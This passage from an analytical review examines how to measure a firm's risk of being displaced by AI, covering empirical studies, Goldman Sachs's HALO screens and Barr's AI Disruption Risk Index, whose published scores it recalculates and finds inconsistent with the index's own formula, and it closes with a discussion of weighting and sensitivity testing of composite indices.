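Firms that invest in AI are displaced about a third less often, although the investment itself has no effect on displacement. Because larger firms tend to invest more, an index that gave firms a better score for investing in AI would rank them slightly better than chance. It would not help a board decide whether to invest.

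Controlling for size solves the problem in this example, since the rates are equal within each row. In real data the hidden advantage might be good managers or a popular product, which are much harder to measure.

Most of the careful work on this question predates ChatGPT. In *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023) measured firms' AI investment by the share of their workers with AI skills, using job advertisements and about 535 million CVs. They compared changes in that share at listed US firms between 2010 and 2018 with changes in how the firms' stocks behaved. This removes the effect of any constant advantage, such as a strong brand, but not of one that was growing for unrelated reasons.

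A separate 2024 study by the same team found that firms that invested more in AI had faster growth in sales and employment, mainly because they brought out more new products. Growing firms may hire more of every kind of worker, so the team used differences in firms' links to universities that were already strong in AI research, which made AI graduates easier to hire whether or not a firm was thriving. The link between AI investment and growth remained, which is the best evidence against the idea that AI investment is merely a sign of a strong firm. The growth was concentrated among larger companies, though, so the benefit may depend on having the data and customers to make use of AI.

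The results on risk are more mixed. When a firm's AI workforce grew by one standard deviation more than average, its market beta, which measures how strongly its shares move with the whole market, rose by 0.05. If a firm's beta went from 1.20 to 1.25, its shares would fall 12.5% instead of 12% when the market fell 10%. The increase was about twice as large on days when the market did well as on days when it did badly. Babina and colleagues think AI gives firms more opportunities to expand, which are worth most in good times. A firm's beta in 2010 did not predict greater investment in AI afterwards, so the increase was not simply a result of riskier firms choosing AI.

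Market beta is the wrong risk measure for a displacement score, because if AI takes one firm's customers, most of the damage appears in that firm's shares and not in the market as a whole. Babina and colleagues also measured firm-specific volatility, which is closer to what a score needs. It declined at firms that invested more in AI, by enough to leave their total volatility unchanged, but the decline was statistically insignificant in some tests. This is at most a hint that such investment makes displacement less likely.

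There are two further reasons for caution. A comparison of 2010 with 2018 includes only firms that existed in both years, so it leaves out companies that failed in between, which might have been the most informative. Also, AI investment in the 2010s usually meant hiring specialists to build prediction tools into products. A firm that buys access to another company's language model today may hire no specialists, and its rivals can quickly buy the same access.

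Subscriber numbers fell at both Shutterstock and Chegg even though the companies adopted AI. Shutterstock (2026) describes itself as supplying "scalable creative and GenAI solutions", and Chegg built its own AI service within a year of ChatGPT's release. There are too few such cases to estimate an effect, and both companies might have done worse without AI.

### Startups and new rivals

The strongest design in the generative-AI period covers very young firms. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, with an average of about 11 workers each. To measure exposure, they applied Eisfeldt and colleagues' occupation scores to each startup's staff in the last quarter before ChatGPT's release. They then compared more and less exposed startups in the same industry and state.

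Studying startups largely avoids confusing the effects of AI with those of firm strength, because all the firms were small and young, and none could have rearranged its staff to suit a product that did not exist yet. Employment followed the same path at more and less exposed startups until ChatGPT came out, then fell almost at once at the more exposed ones. The drop was steepest where the founder had a computer science degree or coding experience. It was not clearly different for serial entrepreneurs or startups with venture capital, which suggests that being able to use the technology mattered more than having good backers.

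Gupta and colleagues report effects for a "fully exposed" startup, in which every task is exposed, compared with one that has no exposure. Average exposure was 31%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the last column scales the effects to a more realistic difference.

| Outcome after ChatGPT's release | Fully exposed startup | Startup 10 points more exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | −8% | −0.8% |
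| Code contributions | +64% | about +6% |
| Chance of being in the top fifth by sales | +25% | about +2.5% |
| Chance of raising venture capital in a period | +21% | about +2% |

Headcount fell at exposed startups while output and sales grew, although the sales data cover fewer than half of the startups and the code data about a fifth. In the IDE results from the years before 2020, firms lost staff and revenue together. Falling headcount alone is therefore not a reliable sign of displacement.

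Exposure also went with more new companies. Gupta and colleagues divided the economy into 8,665 markets, each an industry in one state. In markets with above-average exposure, founders started about 6% more startups per quarter after ChatGPT's release, and those startups were about 7% smaller. Venture-capital firms that had invested mostly in exposed markets made roughly 7% more first investments, which were about 12% smaller. One would expect this if AI made it cheaper to start a company.

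The study did not measure older firms' sales, so it does not show whether the new startups took their customers. The number of active startups in exposed markets rose by only about 1%, which is a small change on average, though it may be enough to hurt an incumbent if one of the newcomers is very good. Some of the increase may also reflect investors' enthusiasm for AI, which could fade sooner than a fall in costs would.

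Creative markets provide more direct evidence, but it is mixed. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examines a platform where customers commission artwork, before and after an advanced image model leaked online. Prices fell, but orders rose enough to increase total revenue, mostly through cheap personal commissions. Existing artists kept most of the market. Goldberg and Lam, by contrast, found that AI images crowded out work made without AI.

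The two results are compatible. A person who commissions a portrait still deals with an artist, who can use AI to work faster. A stock image is a finished file, and the buyer doesn't care who made it. New entrants therefore seem most dangerous where they can sell a complete substitute and customers have no relationship with the seller.

### Size

Firm size is probably the most common control variable in this literature and the trait least tested for a link to displacement. Research on AI investment in the 2010s suggests that large firms gained more from AI, but that doesn't mean small firms lost customers.

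Gupta and colleagues examined 464,877 US firms of all ages in the period since ChatGPT's release. Exposure reduced employment most at firms up to five years old, by about 12% at full exposure. The fall was about 3% at firms that were more than 25 years old and had over 1,000 employees. Old firms with fewer employees grew slightly. These results don't show that age and size protect firms, because the fall in staff at young firms came with higher sales. Large firms may also take longer to reorganise.

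### Physical assets

Many scores treat factories, vehicles and buildings as protection, on the reasonable view that a language model can't drive a lorry or clean a hotel room. Firms that depend on manual work score low on task exposure, but no study seems to have compared sales since 2022 at firms with many physical assets and firms with few.

Gupta and colleagues checked whether startups with many jobs that could be done from home lost more staff after ChatGPT's release. Once they controlled for AI exposure, the share of such jobs made no significant difference. This suggests that physical presence matters only because it keeps AI from doing the task, but the evidence is weak because the study again measures headcount and over a third of the startups are in information technology.

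Physical assets also protect a firm only while customers want what they produce. Kodak's film plants did not protect it once people switched to digital cameras. Investors also sold property and trucking shares during the software sell-off of early 2026, so they did not treat physical assets as complete protection, but their judgement at the time is hardly a reliable guide.

### The traits compared

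| Trait | Direction | Strength of evidence | Seen since ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with a general-purpose model | Raises the risk | Strongest of the traits: lost questions and lost freelance demand, with Reddit as an exception | Yes |
| High switching costs | Probably lower the risk | Weak to moderate: customers stayed in some parts of Getty and left others | Yes |
| Regulation | Probably lowers the risk | Weak: one marketplace's own limits on AI images | Yes, but only for a private rule |
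| Proprietary data | Unclear | Weak: a few companies with conflicting results, and share prices | Yes |
| The firm's own investment in AI | Probably lowers the risk | Moderate for sales growth, weak for displacement | Growth only before; recent cases are discouraging |
| Ease of entry | Probably raises the risk | Moderate that exposure increases entry, weak that entrants displace older firms | Yes |
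| Large size | Unclear | Weak: growth and headcount, not lost customers | Growth only before; headcount since |
| Physical assets | Probably lower the risk | Very weak: mostly inferred from the tasks AI can do | No direct evidence from either period |

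## Combining traits into one index

A chatbot might do most of what one company sells, but that company's customers rarely leave. A second company might sell something a chatbot does less well, but lose a third of its customers every year. Looking at each trait separately doesn't show which company is in more danger, so an analyst has to combine the traits into one number to rank them. The method of combining them can affect the ranking as much as the differences between the companies do.

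### The four steps

To build a composite index, the analyst:

1. chooses the indicators;
2. rescales them to a common range, since nobody can sensibly add a percentage of revenue to a number of subscribers;
3. gives each one a weight; and
4. aggregates them, usually by averaging or multiplying.

The table below uses four invented companies. Overlap is the share of revenue from products that a general-purpose model could replace. Turnover is the share of customers who leave each year, a sign of how easy it is to leave. The analyst rescales both with the lowest and highest values in the sample:

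rescaled value = 10 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The picture library's overlap becomes 10 × (60 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 6.25. The last two columns weight the traits equally. The average is half the sum of the two rescaled values, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product.

| Company | Overlap | Turnover | Overlap, rescaled | Turnover, rescaled | Average | Geometric mean |
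|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation agency | 90% | 10% | 10 | 1.25 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Picture library | 60% | 20% | 6.25 | 3.75 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Gym chain | 10% | 45% | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Payroll software | 20% | 5% | 1.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Averaging the traits gives the gym chain the same score as the picture library, because an average lets a high value on one trait make up for a low value on another. Gym members quit often, but a chatbot can't replace a gym, so the two firms should not score the same. Multiplying the traits corrects this, but it also moves the translation agency below the picture library, although a model could replace nine-tenths of what the agency sells.

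The payroll company's zero depends on which other companies are in the sample. If the analyst added a fifth company that loses only 1% of its customers a year, the payroll company's geometric mean would rise from 0 to 1.1 without any change in its business.

In a weighted average, the weights determine how much of one trait offsets another. If overlap counts for two-thirds and turnover for one-third, two fewer points of turnover offset one extra point of overlap. Analysts seldom have enough data on displaced firms to estimate the weights, so they mostly choose them by judgement, and a different choice can change how firms rank.

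### A checklist for managers

Some consultants skip the weights and the total. Board of Innovation's *AI Disruption Exposure Index*, a consulting firm's worksheet, asks a leadership team to score one business unit or product line from 1 to 5 on eight questions:

- Can AI do the work?
- Would the business model break if it did?
- Would customers accept an AI-based alternative?
- Would regulation allow it?
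- Is AI good enough at the core task?
- Will the company still stand out once AI is widespread?
- Can AI agents take control of the contact with customers?
- How hard is it for a new, AI-based company to enter?

The team plots the scores on a spider chart with one spoke per question and records where its members disagree. It then looks for a pattern and decides what to defend or redesign in the next 90 days.

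The pattern of scores matters more than the total because different kinds of disruption need different responses. *AI is shifting power, margins and control*, by Laura Stevens, describes a consulting client that sells assessments with written reports. Its sales volumes stayed stable, but customers began asking why competitors' reports looked so similar, and discounts became more common. High scores for loss of distinctiveness would point to that problem, while the total might look moderate. The example comes from a consultant who sells advice on the subject, so it illustrates the idea but does not test it.

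The worksheet covers some risks that task scores, patents and annual reports miss. The question about contact with customers, for example, covers what Google's AI answers did to Chegg. But none of the eight questions is about how hard it is for existing customers to leave, which probably affects the risk.

The scores are also hard to compare between companies because managers grade their own business, and one team may give a 4 where another would give a 2. In 2022, Chegg's managers could honestly have given their archive of answers a reassuring score. The scales also differ between questions. A 5 for "AI can do the work" means danger, but a 5 for "new companies find it hard to enter" means safety, so a team has to reverse some answers before the chart makes sense.

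Laura Stevens argues that disruption needs only enough pressure on the right conditions, and that not every condition has to hold at once. An index that multiplies its inputs assumes nearly the opposite, since a single low value can bring the whole score close to zero.

### Goldman Sachs's two ratios

Benzinga's *Winners And Losers Of AI* (2026) describes two screens that Goldman Sachs analysts used to sort companies in February 2026, during the software sell-off. Each screen relates something a company pays for or owns to its revenue, so an analyst can calculate both for thousands of companies.

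For the labour screen, the analysts estimate how exposed a company's jobs are to AI, much as other researchers do with task scores, and combine the estimate with labour costs as a share of revenue. The labour share helps distinguish the invented translation agency from the invented insurer, which both had a task score of 0.50. The agency spends $5 million of its $8 million revenue on wages (62.5%), and the insurer spends $60 million of its $600 million (10%). Multiplying exposure by labour share gives 0.31 for the agency and 0.05 for the insurer. The agency does look much more vulnerable, since its customers are mostly paying for work that AI can do.

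Like the task score, the ratio misses work that the company buys from outsiders. If the agency replaced its own translators with freelancers, its result on the screen would drop from 0.31 to 0.11.

A high result can also be a good sign, since profits rose slightly with exposure in Eisfeldt and colleagues' data. Labour costs are highest relative to revenue in industries such as software, professional services, banks and media, and lowest in industries such as energy, utilities, tobacco and semiconductors.

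Goldman's other screen divides a company's assets, excluding cash and intangibles, by its revenue, on the reasoning that a rival with a language model still can't copy a mine or a pipeline. But the ratio rises when sales fall. A manufacturer with $500 million of plant and $1 billion of revenue has a ratio of 0.5. If it loses half its sales, the ratio doubles to 1.0, and the company looks better protected. Kodak would have looked safer by this measure as people stopped buying film. Read literally, the definition also counts a bank's loans and an insurer's bonds as heavy assets, so it needs adjusting for financial companies.

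*The HALO effect* (Jaisson, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2026), a Goldman Sachs strategy report, uses the label HALO for companies with "heavy assets" and "low obsolescence". Goldman's portfolio of capital-intensive shares had beaten a portfolio of capital-light ones by about 35% since early 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *Goldman Sachs team claims that asset-intensive stocks perform better* (2026). Morgan Stanley has a similar basket drawn from seven areas, including railroads, pipelines, waste management and defence, and proposed the idea first, according to TMTPost's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Recommend HALO Assets* (2026). A basket chosen by sector can't separate a strong company from a weak one in the same industry.

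The returns are poor evidence that physical assets protect companies from AI. Goldman Sachs' *The HALO Effect*, a summary of the research, attributes the shift partly to higher real interest rates, geopolitical tension and the rebuilding of supply chains. A fund of gold miners rose 30.9% from January to 25 February, probably more because of the gold price than because of AI.

Some asset-heavy companies also gain directly from the AI boom. Goldman Sachs estimated in June that capital-intensive shares in emerging markets would have returned 115% since late 2025, against 7% for capital-light ones, and linked the gains to demand for infrastructure (*HALO Stocks in Emerging Markets Could Extend Rally as Heavy Industries Surge* (2026)). A share price reflects both the benefit of supplying data centres and the separate advantage of being hard to replace.

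Goldman Sachs (2026) recommended assessing software companies individually and suggested that investors were applying their fears about AI too broadly. The recovery in software shares by October has so far supported that view. A labour-cost screen alone would have marked down most of the sector.

### The inputs to the ADRI

The AI Disruption Risk Index is the most ambitious of these indices, because it combines AI adoption and defensibility in one formula. Barr calibrated its inputs for 22 industries and applied it to 14 public companies in a working paper. In words, the formula is

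ADRI = gap × speed of adoption × (1 − defensibility) × urgency / constant

The gap is the distance between the company's use of AI and the ceiling for its industry. To find the ceiling, Barr scores the industry from 0 to 10 on six traits and takes a weighted geometric mean. The traits are how much of its work consists of mental tasks that AI could automate (weight 25%), how much usable data it produces (20%), how repetitive its processes are (20%), how little regulation restricts AI (15%), how fast AI is spreading among competitors (10%) and how far AI could replace labour costs (10%). His sources include O\*NET, job advertisements, company filings and AI regulations. For large commercial banks the result is

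8.8^0.25 × 9.2^0.20 × 7.9^0.20 × 5.0^0.15 × 8.4^0.10 × 7.6^0.10 = 7.83

Barr then raises the ceiling to allow for progress in AI. He builds an index of model performance on benchmark tests, which stood at 1.90 after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, against a baseline of 1.00. Banks have a sensitivity of 0.22 to that progress, so their ceiling becomes 7.83 × (1 + 0.22 × 0.90) = 9.38.

The baseline date for that adjustment is inconsistent. Barr dates the baseline of 1.00 to the first quarter of 2024, but in his history of the index the value is 1.00 for 2020 and 1.62 for 2024. Measured from 1.62, the ceiling for banks would be about 8.3.

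To measure how far the company is below the ceiling, Barr scores its data systems, process automation, employees' use of AI, automated decisions, AI products and AI leadership from 0 to 10 and averages the six scores. JPMorgan Chase gets 8.5 for employees' use because about 250,000 of them have access to its in-house AI platform and roughly half use it daily. Its average is 8.22, which leaves a gap of 9.38 − 8.22 = 1.16. With the later baseline, the gap would be only about 0.1, so nearly all of its estimated risk would disappear.

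Zions Bancorporation, a regional bank, averages 3.80 and has a gap of 5.58. Much of that gap reflects a lack of disclosure. Barr gives Zions 2.8 for AI products because its filings disclose none, and grades that evidence as the weakest of four kinds. A bank that used AI without disclosing it would also score low. Barr puts the uncertainty in Zions's average at ±0.62 and in JPMorgan's at ±0.48. JPMorgan's uncertainty matters more because it is larger relative to the bank's gap, which could be anywhere from 0.68 to 1.64.

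Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU's Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework to Help Organizations* describes an AI Adoption Maturity Model that the institute released with Accenture, a consulting firm. The model assesses how well an organisation adopts AI, which is close to what Barr's six company scores measure. Neither the model nor Barr's scores measure whether customers still need a company's product.

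The remaining inputs need fewer steps:

- **Speed of adoption** is the industry's score for how fast AI is spreading among competitors, based on government surveys of firms' AI use and on job advertisements. It runs from 3.3 for construction to 9.5 for cybersecurity. Banks score 8.4.
- **Defensibility** runs from 0 to 1. It is a weighted mean of switching costs, network effects, regulatory barriers and proprietary data. JPMorgan scores 0.88, Goldman Sachs 0.95 and the delivery company UPS 0.45.
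- **Urgency** rises from 1.0 to at most 1.5 as AI improves. With the capability index at 1.90 it is 1 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 1.45. Every company gets the same figure, so it doesn't affect the ranking.
- **The constant** is meant to keep scores between 0 and 10. Barr does not publish its value.

Defensibility requires the most judgement of any input. Barr provides a 25-question survey for scoring companies' AI use and readiness, but none of the questions covers the four defences, and he doesn't say how to weight them. His explanation of JPMorgan's defensibility score of 0.88 also includes the bank's proven ability to run large AI projects, which is counted twice because it already lowers the bank's gap.

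The formula also counts speed and regulation more than once. Fast adoption raises the ceiling, which widens the gap, and then multiplies that gap. For hospitals, Barr applies an extra regulatory penalty of about 26% to the ceiling, which cuts the gap of the hospital chain HCA Healthcare from about 3.0 to 1.13. Regulation also raises HCA's defensibility. Counting regulation twice may be justified, but it gives regulation more influence than a reader would guess.

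### Recalculating the published scores

JPMorgan's published score is 0.5. Its inputs give

1.16 × 8.4 × (1 − 0.88) × 1.45 = 1.70

so the constant must be about 3.4. Salesforce, the business-software company, has a gap of 1.89, a speed of 9.2 and a defensibility of 0.92. With the same constant, the formula gives

1.89 × 9.2 × (1 − 0.92) × 1.45 / 3.4 = 0.6

Barr's table lists an ADRI of 2.1 for Salesforce. The paper's supplement gives the company a defensibility of 0.80, but using that value raises the calculated score only to 1.5. Neither the paper nor the supplement defines the ADRI differently, so the published score does not follow from the published formula.

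Errors like the one for Salesforce also appear for other companies. The next table shows recalculated scores for five companies for which Barr gives a defensibility value, using the constant that JPMorgan's score implies.

| Company | Gap | Speed | Defensibility | Score from the formula | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | 1.16 | 8.4 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.22 | 9.0 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
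| Salesforce (supplement) | 1.89 | 9.2 | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| HCA Healthcare | 1.13 | 5.1 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| UPS | 3.60 | 6.1 | 0.45 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

By the formula, UPS should score about six times as high as HCA, but the published scores are nearly equal. Rounding can't explain differences this large. JPMorgan's 0.5 could stand for anything from 0.45 to 0.55, but that would move the other scores by only about 10%. A different constant can't explain them either, because it would change every score in the same proportion.

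CVS Health, the pharmacy and insurance company, is a clearer case because the problem doesn't depend on its defensibility. With a gap of 0.63 and an industry speed of 5.1, it would score about 1.4 even with no defences, but its published score is 3.1.

Barr publishes a score of 2.6 for Zions but no defensibility value. The formula gives 2.6 only if Zions's defensibility is about 0.87, almost the same as JPMorgan's. Yet Barr uses Zions as his example of a bank that competitors could bypass, and stresses that it buys AI tools its rivals can buy too. A more plausible defensibility of 0.5 would give Zions a score of 10, the index's intended maximum, and a defensibility of zero would give it 20.

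The source of the mismatch is unclear. Barr attributes the scores to his simulation code in a note to his table, but his guide to that code, *AITG Framework* (2026), does not list the ADRI among its outputs. Some scores may be left over from an earlier version of the framework, but the industry ceilings before the adjustment for AI progress don't reproduce them. With the unadjusted hospital ceiling of 4.27, HCA's gap and score would both be zero, because its average is 4.33.

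The errors change the advice Barr's scale gives for some firms. Barr classes scores below 2.5 as low risk and recommends a yearly review, and classes scores from 5.0 to 6.9 as high risk and recommends immediate investment. Recalculating the scores moves HCA from moderate to low and UPS from moderate to high. Barr also reads the score as a yearly percentage chance of displacement, so the errors carry over to those probabilities. Anyone using the ADRI should recalculate it from the inputs instead of relying on the published scores.

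### What multiplying assumes

A company that AI can't threaten, such as a gym chain, doesn't need defences, and a company that nobody can dislodge needn't worry about exposure. The risk score should therefore be zero if either exposure or vulnerability is zero. Multiplying the two does this, but averaging them doesn't.

For this to work, the first part has to measure the threat, but the ADRI's gap mostly measures how far a company lags in using AI, not how far a general-purpose model can replace what the company sells. A homework service that had fully adopted AI would have no gap and so would score zero, even if every student could get the answers free from a chatbot.

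The formula also assumes that a strong defence cancels most of the gap, however wide it is. At a defensibility of 0.95, only a twentieth of the gap counts. That is plausible for a bank whose rivals need a licence and a lot of capital, but less so for defences that only help a firm keep existing customers, since Chegg and Getty's iStock both had trouble attracting new ones.

A defence may also work against one threat but not another. Switching costs discourage Salesforce's customers from moving to a rival, but they don't stop a customer with fewer sales staff from paying for fewer accounts. Salesforce's strong results in 2026 are so far consistent with a low exposure score, though long contracts could be delaying any losses from customers cutting accounts.

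Averaging a firm's defences before scoring its threats can hide a severe one. For example, a hypothetical software company faces two threats from AI, each with a severity of 8 out of 10. Rivals could copy its product, against which its defensibility is 0.9, and customers could need fewer accounts, against which it is 0.1. Averaging the defences first gives a moderate score of 8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4. Scoring the threats separately gives 0.8 for rivals and 7.2 for lost accounts.

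Averaging can also make a company look too weak. If the four defences in the ADRI had equal weights, a company with an absolute legal monopoly and no other protection would have a defensibility of 0.25. Three-quarters of its gap would still count, even though no rival could legally take its customers.

Small differences in judgement have large effects on the score when defensibility is high, so the ADRI is least reliable for the companies it rates as safest. Lowering Salesforce's defensibility from 0.92 to 0.80 multiplies its score by 2.5, because the unprotected share rises from 0.08 to 0.20. Lowering UPS's by the same amount, from 0.45 to 0.33, raises its score by only about a fifth.

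Multiplying also makes the index sensitive to where each scale puts its zero. Barr's rescaling rule should give the industry with the slowest adoption a speed of about 0 and the fastest about 10, but his published speeds start at 3.3. If he applied the rule, logistics would drop from 6.1 to about 4.5, and UPS's score would fall by roughly a quarter, while JPMorgan's would hardly change. A construction company would score about zero however far behind it was and however weak its defences. An average would be much less sensitive to such a shift.

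There is little evidence on how exposure and defensibility combine. The closest is Kakhbod and colleagues' work on patents, where the link between exposure and lower profits was only slightly stronger in more crowded markets. Exposure and weak defences do seem to reinforce each other, but much less than a formula that lets a strong defence cancel nearly all of the exposure would imply. Crowdedness is only a rough stand-in for weak defences, so the result is a reason to doubt the ADRI's formula but not a basis for a better one.

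## How much the ranking depends on the weights

Changing how indicator scores are averaged can reverse a ranking. In a hypothetical example, two firms are scored from 0 to 10 on three indicators of vulnerability. Firm X scores 9 for how much its product overlaps with what a chatbot can do, 2 for how easily its customers can leave, and 8 for how easily new rivals can enter. Firm Y scores 6 on all three. With equal weights, X's arithmetic mean is 6.3 and Y's is 6.0, so X looks more at risk. But X's low score for customers leaving reduces its geometric mean, (9 × 2 × 8)^(1/3), to 5.2, while Y's is still 6.0, so Y looks more at risk by that method.

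Changing the weights can reverse the order too:

| Weights on overlap, leaving and entry | X, average | X, geometric mean | Y, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.3 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 5.9 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 7.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

With the arithmetic average, Y moves ahead of X if the weight on how easily customers can leave rises by seven percentage points. With the geometric mean, X moves ahead if that weight falls below about 24%. An analyst could therefore put either firm first using weights that few people would question.

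Y's overall score stays at 6.0 whatever the weights, because its three component scores are the same. The weights matter for firms with uneven scores, like X. Investors most need an index for these firms, since a firm that is weak on everything is easy to rank without one.

### Stated weight and real influence

An indicator with a weight of 40% usually doesn't account for 40% of the result, as Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) explain in *Ratings and rankings*. They give the example of a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so gives each a weight of one-third.

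Suppose that publications, teaching and administration are unrelated, and that publications have a variance of 7 among the staff while the other two have a variance of 1 each. Publications then account for 7/9 of the variation in the overall score, and teaching and administration for 1/9 each. (Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63 for the last two, but by their own formula the three shares should add up to one.) A member of staff who wants a better score should publish more and can almost ignore teaching.

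The dean could fix this by rescaling the three indicators so that they vary equally, but indicators that are correlated with each other would still count for more. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the overall score, against 0.23 for publications, so teaching counts nearly three times as much as publications under equal weights. An index of AI vulnerability that included both a firm's task score and its share of office staff would have the same problem, because both mostly separate desk work from manual work.

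Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's real influence by its main effect, the share of the variation in the overall score that would disappear, on average, if the indicator could be held fixed. They calculated it for six published indices, including a 2008 university ranking from the Times Higher Education Supplement:

| Indicator | Stated weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review by academics | 40% | 0.82 |
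| Review by recruiters | 10% | 0.54 |
| Citations per member of staff | 20% | 0.41 |
| Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 0.20 |
| International students | 5% | 0.17 |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 |

The main effects add up to more than one because the indicators overlap. Recruiters' opinions had half the weight of the teacher-student ratio but more than twice its influence, presumably because recruiters and academics admire the same universities. In most of the cases Paruolo and colleagues examined, no set of positive weights would have given every indicator its intended importance, because the indicators were correlated.

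The ADRI multiplies the AI gap, the industry's speed of adoption and the unprotected share (one minus defensibility) without weighting them, but they do not seem to influence the score equally. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so their influence can be compared in the same way. For JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Salesforce, HCA and UPS, using scores calculated from the formula, the squared correlation with the log of the score is about 0.69 for the unprotected share, 0.48 for the gap and 0.16 for speed.

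The correlation with speed is also negative. The formula is meant to mark companies in fast-adopting industries as more at risk, but in this group they get lower scores because they also have the strongest defences. Five companies are far too few to estimate these figures well, but the figures suggest that the ADRI ranks large companies mainly by the input that depends most on judgement.

### How to test a ranking

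The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats a test of robustness as one of the regular steps in building an index. It uses an index of countries' technological achievement as its running example and compares the rankings that different weights and formulas produce. Paruolo and colleagues describe a fuller stress test, by Saisana and others in 2005, that treats every doubtful choice as uncertain, including how to fill in missing data and which indicators to include. For a ranking of firms, a good test would go roughly like this:

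1. Draw the weights at random several thousand times, over a range wide enough to cover any weights that a sensible person might defend.
2. Switch between different ways of rescaling the indicators and of combining them.
3. Let each judged score vary by about as much as two raters would disagree.
4. Rank the firms afresh each time, and report each firm's range of ranks along with its average.

The ranking depends heavily on the width of the range in step 1. If every possible set of weights is equally likely, X ranks as more at risk than Y in 62% of draws using the average and in 42% using the geometric mean. An analyst with no strong reason to prefer either method should treat X and Y as tied.

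If the analyst lets each weight move by no more than five percentage points from one-third, X ranks higher in 99.7% of draws with the average and in none with the geometric mean. Two analysts, one using each method, could therefore both conclude that the ranking was robust and still disagree about which firm was more exposed.

The choice of rescaling method matters most when one firm has an extreme value. Suppose four companies lose 5%, 10%, 12% and 60% of their customers a year. Rescaling to a 0–10 range using the lowest and highest values gives them scores of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 10, so the indicator hardly distinguishes the first three. Scoring them by rank would spread them out evenly. Standardising, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, gives every indicator the same variance. But Paruolo and colleagues warn that it works less well on very skewed data and makes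 scores hard to compare between years if the average and spread change.

After the random draws, the analyst will want to know which choice caused most of the movement. A Sobol index answers that:

S = variance of the average result for each setting of a choice / variance of all results

The six scores for X in the first table have a variance of 0.632. Averaging the scores from the two methods gives 5.8, 5.3 and 6.8 for the three sets of weights, and these averages have a variance of 0.365. The Sobol index for the weights is therefore 0.365 / 0.632 = 0.58, and the index for the choice between the average and the geometric mean is 0.42. The remainder, less than 0.01, comes from the interaction between the two choices. Both indices are first-order, and total-effect indices would add the interaction. The main effects in the university table are also first-order indices, but calculated across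 universities instead of across an analyst's choices.

Testing how much a ranking depends on its weights is not new. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) reviewed more than twenty composite indicators and included a chapter on uncertainty and sensitivity, and the OECD has used randomly drawn weights to test its own index scores.

### Barr's weight test

Barr ran a test of this kind on the industry scores that feed the ADRI. He drew 10,000 sets of weights at random and found that industries moved an average of 0.19 places. He concludes that the data, rather than the choice of weights, determine the rankings.

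Barr tested only a narrow range of weights. He describes the range as ±5%, which means five percentage points according to his supplement, so a weight of 25% could be anywhere from 20% to 30%. That is a fairly large change for the smallest weights, which are 10%, but no draw could differ much from the original weights overall.

It also covered few industries. The main text refers to nine, but the supplement and the published table cover only five:

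| Industry | Base score | Range in 90% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Software for particular industries | 9.06 | 8.79–9.28 |
| Financial services | 7.83 | 7.50–8.15 |
| Industrial distribution | 6.43 | 6.01–6.84 |
| Healthcare services | 4.27 | 3.97–4.57 |
| Construction | 4.26 | 3.90–4.61 |

Each industry scores more than a point above the next, except that the last two are nearly tied. Weight changes this small could hardly reorder the first three, so the test was likely to show a stable ranking.

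Healthcare and construction, the last two industries, probably changed places in some draws. Barr writes that no pair of industries exchanged rank in any draw, but then the average shift would have been zero. If healthcare and construction swapped in 47.5% of draws and nothing else moved, the average shift across the five industries would be 0.19 (2 × 0.475 / 5), which matches the reported figure.

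His full list of 22 industries would have been a harder test. Large commercial banks score 7.83 and legal services 7.80. Moving two points of weight from the data an industry produces to its freedom from regulation reverses their order, lowering banks to about 7.7 and leaving legal services at about 7.8. Digital health, e-commerce and media score within 0.02 of one another.

Barr also reports that the order stayed the same when he standardised the inputs, and when he replaced the geometric mean with a weighted average. The second claim doesn't match his published inputs, which give construction a weighted average of about 4.4 and healthcare, after its regulatory penalty, about 4.3, reversing their order.

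The test's more serious limitation is that it covers only the ranking of industries. Barr reports no such test for firms' ADRI scores, which matter more to anyone choosing between two companies than a swap between hospitals and builders. Changing the weights can leave the order of industries the same and still change a firm's score a lot if the firm is close to its industry's ceiling. Applying the range for financial services to JPMorgan, with Barr's adjustment for AI progress, puts its ceiling between 8.98 and 9.76. Its gap could then be anywhere from 0.77 to 1.54, so its ADRI at one end would be twice that at the other. For Zions, which is much further from the ceiling, the gap would range only from about 5.2 to 6.0.

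Barr calculates Sobol indices for his estimate of the value an owner could create per dollar spent on AI, but not for the ADRI. For Zions, the assumed price at which the owner later sells the company accounts for 50% of the variance, the assumed share of the possible gains that it captures accounts for 44%, and the AI gap accounts for less than 1%. Running the same analysis on the ADRI would be more useful to someone worried about displacement.

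### Small changes in defensibility

Scoring JPMorgan's defensibility at 0.80 instead of 0.88 raises its ADRI by two-thirds, whereas moving from the base industry score to either end of Barr's range of weights changes it by only about a third. A difference of 0.08 is not large for a judgement of this kind, since Barr's two figures for Salesforce differ by 0.12.

The result also depends on how the four defences are weighted, which Barr leaves open. Suppose a bank scores 0.90 for switching costs, 0.70 for network effects, 0.98 for regulation and 0.94 for data. With equal weights, its defensibility is 0.88. If network effects count for half and the other three share the rest equally, its defensibility drops to 0.82 and its ADRI rises by 50%, even though its score for each defence is the same.

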